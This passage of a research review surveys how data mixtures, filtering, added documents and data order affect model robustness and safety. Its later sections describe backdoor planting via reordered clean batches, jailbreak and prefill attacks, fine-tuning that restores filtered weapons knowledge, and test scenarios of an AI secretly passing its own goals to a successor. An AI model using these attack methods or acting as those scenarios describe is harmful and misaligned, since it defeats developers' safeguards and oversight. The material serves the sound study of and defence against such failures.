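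The capacity argument may also help explain why dilution weakens memorisation more than backdoors. Each bit used to store a rule such as "write gibberish after this string" helps predict many tokens in every poisoned document, whereas a bit used to store a birth date helps predict only a few, so the rule should be worth storing at a much smaller share of the data. However, Gu and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their theory describes a fully trained model, not one that sees most of its data once.

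### When the average hides a failure

A skewed mixture can also teach a model a shortcut that works on most of the data and fails elsewhere. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95 per cent of waterbirds appeared against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land.

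They then trained an image classifier to tell the two kinds of birds apart. It labelled every training image correctly and averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on test images. But it relied partly on the background instead of the bird, so its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0 per cent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) also reports perfect training accuracy on this dataset and identifies the failing group as waterbirds on land.

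The average barely reflects this failure because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land, so getting every test image of this kind wrong would have lowered the average by 1.2 percentage points.

The problem also occurred with data that the researchers had not composed. In a collection of celebrity portraits, a classifier for hair colour averaged 94.8 per cent accuracy but scored only 41.1 per cent on its worst group. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A language model that judged whether two sentences contradict each other averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy and scored 65.7 per cent on its worst group. In its training data, words such as "never" often appeared in contradictory pairs.

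Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct the shortcut by changing the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)

where Lg is the average loss on group g. For convex losses, they prove that the solution also minimises the average loss on some reweighted mixture of the groups, so the method amounts to choosing better proportions.

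For neural networks, the new objective worked reliably only when the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss left in any group, so changing the groups' weights makes little difference. With a strong penalty on large parameters, the new objective reached 84.6 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 96.6 per cent average accuracy. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 21.3 per cent.

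Developers can use this method only if they know which groups matter and can label them in the training data. The improvement may also be fragile. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

### Why CLIP copes better with unfamiliar images

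A broader training mixture can make a model more reliable under new conditions. OpenAI trained its CLIP models to match 400 million images with text from the web. Their accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower on a new version of the ImageNet test set than on the original, whereas most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of this difference: the amount of training data, its content, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective.

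Models that score higher on ImageNet usually do better on other test sets too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Fang and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

The expected accuracy was derived from many models trained on ImageNet. Earlier studies had found that training on random subsets of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data was an unlikely cause of differences in effective robustness.

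Fang and colleagues tested whether training with text makes image models more robust. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one model on the images with this text, using CLIP's objective, and another on the same images with category labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP models.

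The researchers then tried the reverse, using a more varied collection of about 15 million Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet. A second model learned first from the images alone and then from category labels, which they assigned by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7 per cent and had similar effective robustness. Other models trained on ImageNet with objectives related to CLIP's showed little or no such robustness. Changing the text prompts did not explain the robustness either.

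These comparisons are good evidence that the training data caused the difference, but weaker evidence about which property of the data was responsible. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but the collections also differed in subject matter and in how people gathered them. Captions probably helped indirectly, by letting developers train on images that no one had labelled by hand. If so, the gain in robustness depended on the same kind of uncurated web data that exposes a model to poisoning.

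### How developers choose a mixture

Developers used to set proportions largely by judgement, or by trial and error. Newer methods predict the result of a mixture from small training runs. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, use the formula

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from source i, and r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the m sources in the training data. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change in the mixture can remove, and kᵢ sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how training on source j affects performance on source i, and is negative when that training helps.

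Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages, then used it to predict the losses for 8 others. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses gave errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105. In a separate test with five broader sources, most had little effect on one another. However, training on dialogue improved performance on internet text, and training on code and mathematics hurt performance on prose.

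Fitting the formula with full-sized models would cost too much, so the method works in four steps:

1. Train small models on several mixtures, using relatively little data.
2. For each mixture, fit a curve of loss against training steps and extend it to the planned number of steps.
3. Fit a second curve of loss against model size and extend it to the planned size.
4. Fit the mixing law to these predicted losses and find the shares that minimise the total.

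A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of the chosen mixture performed about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48 per cent more steps.

The answer depends heavily on the text that developers use to measure the total loss. Suppose there are only two sources, code and web text, with invented coefficients and a share r of code:

L_code = 1 + 2 × exp(−3r)

L_web = 2.5 + exp(−2(1 − r))

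If both losses count equally, the best share of code is 62 per cent. If the loss on web text counts for 90 per cent of the total, the best share is 18 per cent. The same data and formula produce different results because the developer's priorities differ.

Several later studies have tried to improve the formula or questioned how reliable such methods are. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that existing methods often set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately, which made their benefits inconsistent. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that Ye and colleagues' law relates loss only to the mixture, so extending it to larger models requires more sample runs. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), like Gu and colleagues, treats competition for limited capacity as one reason mixtures affect loss. It reports better mixtures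 than the exponential formula produced.

Small test models are another weak point. *RegMix* used 512 models of 1 million parameters each to choose a mixture for a model a thousand times larger. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), this assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays much the same as models grow. Gu and colleagues' thresholds are a reason to doubt this assumption, because a small model may learn nothing from a source that would benefit a large one. A smooth formula fitted only to shares below such a threshold would also fail to predict the jump.

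### What these methods optimise

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3. They trained small and large models on the same mixtures to test whether the mixtures ranked in the same order at both sizes. Rankings from models with 1 million parameters had a correlation of only 0.73 with those from models with 1 billion, compared with more than 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million. The team chose small models with 30 million parameters and a version of Ye and colleagues' formula. The method trains three small models for each source, plus three more, so 24 topics require 75 training runs.

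Chen and colleagues minimise the average loss on correct answers to 52 tasks, which cover mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, rather than loss on general text. These tasks do not measure safety, and neither do the quality grades that Ettinger and colleagues used to decide how often to repeat each web page. A mixture could therefore score well while making the model more likely to leak private text or follow a harmful request.

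The chosen proportions can also affect security directly. For example, a poisoned page among Olmo 3's mathematical web pages would have appeared 4.5 times on average in the training mix, without extra effort by the attacker.

Chen and colleagues limit repetition to protect performance, citing earlier work in which up to four passes over the same data caused negligible harm to a model's abilities. That limit does not guarantee privacy, since four copies of a passage could measurably affect a Hubble model's loss.

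Developers could add a safety score to the average, since the method works with any result they can measure and predict. A test of refusals or deception would be hard to run on models with 30 million parameters, which are probably too weak to follow the instructions. Loss on harmful or private text would be easier to measure at that size, but a model that predicts harmful text well will not necessarily produce it after post-training.

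## Experiments that add or remove content to change safety

Developers choose data mixtures mainly to improve capabilities, but they can also try to make models safer by removing content that might do harm or adding content that might improve behaviour. Researchers have tested this with toxic text, hazardous knowledge and text about AI.

### Toxic text

Developers commonly remove toxic text, such as insults, slurs and threats, from web corpora because models imitate what they train on. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) showed that later training does not fully undo the effect of training on toxic text. Further training on selected text made language models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but they still produced it in response to some prompts.

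In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of training data also made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas, as Li, Chen and colleagues recount in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Other researchers looked for alternatives to filtering. Korbak and colleagues (2023) built human preferences into pretraining instead of leaving them to post-training. Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) labelled training text as toxic or non-toxic, then used the non-toxic label in prompts to the finished model.

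Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately added toxic text to the training data of models with 1 billion parameters. They combined C4, a filtered web corpus, with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

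They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally to make a prediction. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless text by these numbers, then shifted the numbers in the harmless direction as the model wrote. The table compares models trained on no 4chan data with models trained on 10 per cent 4chan data. An automated tool rated the toxicity of their responses to two sets of prompts from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much each correction damaged the model.

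| Correction | ToxiGen prompts, 0% / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
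| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic. Steering worked best on models whose training data was about 10 per cent 4chan posts, and less well when the share was higher.

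The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so it gave the correct next token about 54 per cent of its former probability on average. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, since both ended with a loss of nearly 2.9. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Preference training gives clearer support, because it more than halved toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for the 4chan model at almost the same loss as for the clean model.

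Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how models represent concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the rare features became more frequent in the training data. Toxicity would be a rare feature in a filtered corpus, so steering against it would disturb unrelated features. Probes in the larger models were roughly one percentage point more accurate when the models had been trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than without it, which offers some support for this explanation. Less entanglement should also make strong steering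 less damaging, but strong steering damaged the 4chan model more.

The researchers also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, 38.5 per cent of 200 attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the clean one. The difference of 15 attacks could be due to chance. Without steering, more than four in five attacks succeeded against both models.

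### Hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked better against specific technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a biological weapon. They focused mainly on open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. Earlier safeguards for such models relied on post-training, and attackers could usually undo them with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

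The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They built their filter in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. A program passed every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90 per cent of the corpus.
2. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, examined the remaining documents and picked out those to remove.

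For one filtered model, the filter used only the first stage and removed every document that the list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of midtraining documents. For another, the filter used both stages in midtraining and removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents there. Other text replaced the removed documents, so all models trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

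To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

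The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder test. On the multiple-choice version, they did better than random guessing but worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the sensitive papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted this better than models protected by post-training alone. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

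This resistance has limits. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the cost of computing would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Their estimate of the protection would also fall if someone found a stronger attack than those they tried.

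The protection also fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. An agent that can search the web could therefore find and use information that was filtered out of its training data. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models reduced their ability to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied abstracts.

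A developer who keeps control of a model could make use of this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology that is kept out of the model's training data.

The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for factual knowledge suggest that an imperfect filter can work by making a fact too rare for the model to learn, even if some mentions remain. No one has tested this directly, and the same filter might protect a larger model less.

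### Facts and tendencies

These results appear to conflict, since filtering made models ignorant of dangerous biology but made their toxicity harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues propose that knowledge and tendencies depend on training data in different ways. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them has little else to reconstruct it from. Being rude or complying with a harmful request needs no special information, so a model can pick up these tendencies from many kinds of text. A model may also need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

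In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a corpus in which they had removed harmful text or rewritten it in a safer form. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models, even after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. In their own tests, variants of a filtered model did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and prompts containing a few examples could still make the variants misbehave.

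A model can also work out dangerous answers from harmless statements. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. The statement "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as a useful warning, but naming drug B to someone who wants to cause heart failure is harmful. They trained small models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data, then taught them to refuse harmful requests.

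When Li, Tang and colleagues removed only the harmful statements, the models could still infer them from the warnings. An attacker who wrote the first words of the model's answer got harmful information in 30.6 per cent of cases, and harmless fine-tuning raised the rate to 43.2 per cent. Rewriting the harmful statements as descriptions of dangerous behaviour led to higher rates, of 43.0 per cent before the fine-tuning and 62.0 per cent after it. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

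The last result partly explains O'Brien and colleagues' success. Their filter also removed far more than explicit weapons instructions, including much ordinary science. Other documents in a large web corpus could make up for most of the lost general knowledge, whereas the warnings were a large part of what the model had to learn in the artificial world.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose going beyond filtering and rewriting by inserting a short safety verdict into the pretraining text about every hundred words. In the artificial world, they removed the harmful statements and added verdicts to the remaining text. The two attack rates were then 7.6 and 2.2 per cent, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0 per cent. They also trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text with verdicts. It resisted attacks on its prompts better than SafeLM and a standard model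 did, although all three refused nearly all direct harmful requests. The model continues to write verdicts as it answers and has learned to stop after an unsafe one, so the gain comes from both the pretraining data and this built-in check.

### Text about AI itself

Web corpora also contain a lot of text about how AI systems behave, from films about murderous robots to research on deceptive models. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on this text to predict what an AI assistant would do. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this concern self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on accounts of misbehaving AI learns to misbehave.

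Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by varying the text about AI in a pretraining corpus. They compared four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model trained on a corpus without most text about AI. A list of terms flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the midtraining data.
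- The third model trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- The fourth model trained on the ordinary corpus plus the same share of documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action.

The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Many of the positive ones described an AI that considers a harmful action and explained why the AI decides against it. Like the prose Hu and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, these documents described behaviour instead of demonstrating it in a chat.

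To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had another model write 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The first 2,671 questions were based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on an AI safety textbook. The researchers wrote synthetic documents only for the first set, with an average of about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents per question.

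The researchers then gave all models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table shows the misalignment rate, in per cent, before and after this post-training. In the test after post-training, the researchers told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table also includes models that were given the synthetic documents only late in training.

| Text about AI in training | First set, before | Second set, before | First set, after | Second set, after |
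|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
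| Aligned AI added after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Filtered, aligned AI added throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Positive documents had the largest effect. Before post-training, they cut the misalignment rate on the first set from 45 to 9 per cent. After post-training, the rate was 34 per cent without these documents and 9 per cent with them. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and program code, about 730 million tokens in all, did not noticeably change the models' misalignment rates.

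### What the questionnaire measures

For each question in the first set, the training data included thousands of positive documents about similar situations, which came close to giving the model the answers. The second set is a better test because its questions had no such documents. The misalignment rate on that set still fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had learned more than answers to particular questions. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, about the same kinds of risk and in the same format.

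Including negative documents throughout training had a weaker effect than the headline figures suggest. It raised the misalignment rate from 45 to 51 per cent on the first set and left it at 40 per cent on the second. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the model showed no overall preference for the misaligned action even after training on more than 5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI. After post-training, it was less misaligned than the unfiltered model on both sets.

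That outcome resembles the result for toxic text, where exposure to bad examples made later correction easier, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation. In their late-stage runs, however, where the negative documents appeared only in midtraining or after it, the misalignment rate rose well above 50 per cent on both question sets. Post-training lowered the rate, but these models remained more misaligned than the unfiltered one. They had seen only about a tenth as many tokens of negative text as the model that saw it throughout training. These runs are therefore the strongest evidence here that stories of misaligned AI can make a model more misaligned, and they show that the effect depends on when the model sees them.

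The filtered model's lower misalignment rate is harder to interpret. The blocklist included the names of AI companies and fictional robots and general technical terms such as "transformer", and it removed documents on software, biology and military affairs. The lower rate could come from removing negative stories about AI, removing nearly all discussion of AI, or other changes in the training mixture. On a personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's, which suggests that it had learned only a vague concept of how an AI should behave.

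The results may also reflect chance differences between training runs, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition. Each run cost about $35,000. Their error bars cover variation from the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, but not variation between training runs. A difference of 36 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point difference between the unfiltered model and the one with negative documents throughout might be.

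A choice between two written options also reveals little about what an agent would do over a long task with real tools, but the models were too weak to be tested on such tasks. To check that the questions measure something relevant, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time under normal instructions and 99 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI. This confirms that a capable model can tell which option is misaligned, but it also shows that a model can easily pick the right answer regardless of what it would do in practice.

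### How late the documents can come

If positive documents work late in training, developers can train an existing model on them without repeating pretraining. The midtraining runs included about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents in the last 9 per cent of base training. When the prompt told the model to be harmless, the misalignment rate on the first set after post-training was 13.8 per cent, which kept about four fifths of the improvement from adding documents throughout. Without that instruction, midtraining kept only about half of the improvement. The rate was 24.2 per cent, compared with 34.9 for the unfiltered model and 13.2 for the model with positive documents throughout.

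Adding the documents after midtraining worked better than adding them during it. The model trained on another 1 billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. After post-training, its misalignment rate was 9.4 per cent with the instruction and 15.2 per cent without it. It trained on as much synthetic text as the midtraining model, but later and at a far higher concentration, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from timing rather than concentration. The next section covers studies that varied the timing of safety data more systematically.

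### Removing bad content or adding good content

Adding positive documents about AI reduced misalignment more than filtering out negative ones. After post-training, filtering lowered the misalignment rate on the first set by 6 percentage points, and adding positive documents lowered it by 24. Doing both lowered it by a further 2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with one run per condition. Positive documents are also cheap, at about $500 per billion synthetic tokens.

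However, the comparison favours addition, because Tice and colleagues wrote the positive documents for the kinds of situation in the test. They also tried fiction about good AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories had much less effect, even though they contained 881 million tokens, more than the targeted documents in the midtraining runs. Too much of the text may have been plot and scenery, or the models may have been too small to apply the stories' lessons to a question about shutdown. Either way, documents aimed at specific situations worked better, but a developer has to anticipate those situations to write them.

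Targeted documents do not always prevent bad behaviour that arises in other ways. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which is known to make models misbehave far beyond those subjects. All four models misbehaved in this way, including the one trained on positive documents. Anthropic researchers had more success with documents aimed at a particular cause, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Their model had learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad removed the wider misbehaviour.

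Adding content has so far failed as a defence against hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding biology papers that another model had rewritten with false information. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

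Each method can reduce general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear loss from removing about 9 per cent of the documents, though standard benchmarks could miss gaps in specialised biology. Adding positive documents about AI throughout training lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49 to 45 per cent, while adding them late lowered it to 47 per cent. Part of that difference may be chance variation between runs.

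The evidence therefore supports filtering out facts that a model should not know and adding examples of behaviour that it should show. How much the added examples matter in a commercial model is disputed. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers pretraining a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training. Some of Tice and colleagues' figures support this view. OLMo 3, a released model of similar size, had a misalignment rate of 13.3 per cent on the first set with the same instruction to be harmless, and its predecessor OLMo 2 had a rate of 7.7 per cent. Neither was trained on the synthetic documents. The unfiltered model had a rate of 33.5 per cent, but its post-training used most of OLMo 3's recipe without the reinforcement learning, and its pretraining was much shorter.

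These comparisons do not isolate the effect of post-training, because the released models also differ in their pretraining data. But they show that a model can score low on this questionnaire without special documents about AI. A better test would add the documents to the training data of a model with extensive post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking, then measure its behaviour as an agent on long tasks.

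## Experiments that change the order of the data

Changing the order of the training data doesn't alter any of the documents. An attacker might therefore reorder the data to avoid leaving the kind of evidence that planted documents and skewed mixtures leave in the corpus, which an auditor could in principle find. Developers who want a safe model also have to decide when in training to include text about harm.

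### Attacks that alter no example

Shumailov and colleagues, who derived the order-dependent part of a training pass, also used it to design an attack. The attacker controls only the program that feeds examples to the model. During the first pass over the data, the program works normally but copies every example, and the attacker trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. From the second pass on, the program ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and delivers it in a chosen order, such as lowest loss to highest.

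One version of the attack changes only the order of the batches. The other regroups the examples into new batches, so a batch may contain only easy examples or only hard ones. The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers for two datasets of small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one of news articles (AG News). The ranges cover four ways of ordering the data.

| Dataset | No attack | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
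|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 |
| AG News | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 |

With regrouped pictures, the models did best in the first pass, before the attack began, and then fell to nearly random guessing.

Theory explains why regrouping does more damage. Take a single parameter, and let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation of the batch gradients, which are normally distributed. Let the second derivatives lie between m and M. Delivering the batches from the largest gradient to the smallest is then sure to increase the expected order-dependent term if

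σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1)

Averaging over more examples makes σ smaller. Batches with 100 times as many examples have a tenth of the spread, so there is less to gain from rearranging whole batches. A program that chooses the examples in each batch can restore the spread by grouping similar examples.

Much of the loss from reordering shown in the table probably came from reusing the same batches and the same random crops of the pictures in every pass. When the program drew new batches and crops for each pass, reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 percentage points, while regrouping still kept the best accuracy at about 35 per cent or less. In one test, the program reordered the batches only in the tenth pass, and accuracy was still about 3 points lower after 100 passes.

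### Planting a backdoor with clean examples

An attacker who controls the order of the data can also plant a backdoor using only clean examples. In plain gradient descent, a batch affects the model only through its average gradient, so a clean batch with the same average gradient as a poisoned one produces the same update. For example, in a model with one parameter, two clean examples with gradients of 1 and −2 have an average gradient of −0.5, so they change the model exactly as a poisoned batch with an average gradient of −0.5 would.

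To use this, the attack program first computes the gradient for a batch of pictures that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. It then draws 300 random batches of real pictures with correct labels and delivers the batch X with the smallest distance

‖∇L(poisoned batch) − ∇L(X)‖

The model never trains on a picture that contains the trigger.

Shumailov and colleagues tried this on a classifier that had already trained on CIFAR-10 for ten passes. Without an attack, it put about 10 per cent of the pictures with a trigger into the attacker's class, which is what chance predicts for ten classes. Training on real poisoned pictures raised the rate to over 99 per cent. With clean pictures only, the results depended on the trigger and on whether the attacker could compute gradients on the model itself. The ranges cover three batch sizes:

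| Trigger | Attacker has the model | Attacker has only a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | 69–91% | 49–68% |
| Nine white lines | 22–34% | 16–18% |

For the flag-like pattern, success also varied widely by target class, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same.

These attacks require code inside the training system, for instance in the operating system, the storage service or the software that draws random samples, so an outsider who can only edit web pages cannot mount them. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the data and, with a surrogate model, no access to the model being attacked. Someone with that much control could probably alter the data too, but unlike reordering, that would show up in a comparison with the original files. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the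 randomness behind their batches came from.

Several conditions are different for large language models. The ranking attack needs a full pass to collect the data, and pretraining takes roughly one pass in total. Finding a clean batch with the right gradient is also a matter of luck. If a share q of random batches matches well enough, the number of batches the attacker has to try, for a probability 1 − p of finding one, is

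n = ln p / ln(1 − q)

If 1 per cent of batches would work (q = 1 per cent), an attacker must draw about 300 batches (n) for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which is the number Shumailov and colleagues drew. If only one batch in a million would work, n is about three million. Good matches should be much rarer when a model has billions of parameters, and computing each candidate's gradient takes about as much work as a training step. But a larger corpus offers more batches to choose from, so Shumailov and colleagues expect the attack to become more effective as datasets grow.

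Their evidence on text is limited. Reordering batches made no clear difference to the news classifier, a simple model that averages word vectors, although they report that similar backdoor attacks work on language tasks. Fine-tuning seems more vulnerable to reordering than pretraining, because it often makes several passes over a small dataset in small batches.

### Training on easy text first

Most people who choose an order for training data want a better model. The usual idea is that a model should learn simple patterns before rare or complicated ones, as a pupil does. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested this with Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. They cut the Pile into passages of 2,048 tokens and trained each model on 300 billion tokens. Every model saw the same passages, either in random order or sorted from low to high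 on one of three scores:

- the age at which people usually learn the words in the passage
- how common the words are
- how varied the verbs are

Trained models tended to have a lower loss on low-scoring passages, so these were easier in that sense.

No order improved the models in general. The differences appeared in a few items of BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average on questions in which the question word stands for the object of the verb. The gain was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million parameters. The same order raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on sentences about causing something to happen. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases such as "at least" and "at most". Sorting by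 age of learning had no consistent effect.

Order also changed how steadily the small models trained. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale,

noise scale = total variance of the batch gradient / squared length of the average gradient

A high value means that individual batches are a poor guide to the direction that would reduce the overall loss. The value was often higher under random order in models of up to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, random order also led to a rise in loss late in training, and a few directions came to dominate the layer that produces the token probabilities. These effects were mostly absent under the sorted orders. The differences between orders were smaller at 410 million parameters, and they were also small in an additional comparison of two orders at 1 billion.

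Sorting from high to low verb variety, instead of low to high, lost much of the accuracy gain. But Elgaar and Amiri cannot attribute the effects to difficulty alone, because sorting the passages also changed when text from each source appeared. The frequency order put much of the program code and technical questions early, medical abstracts in the middle and general web pages late.

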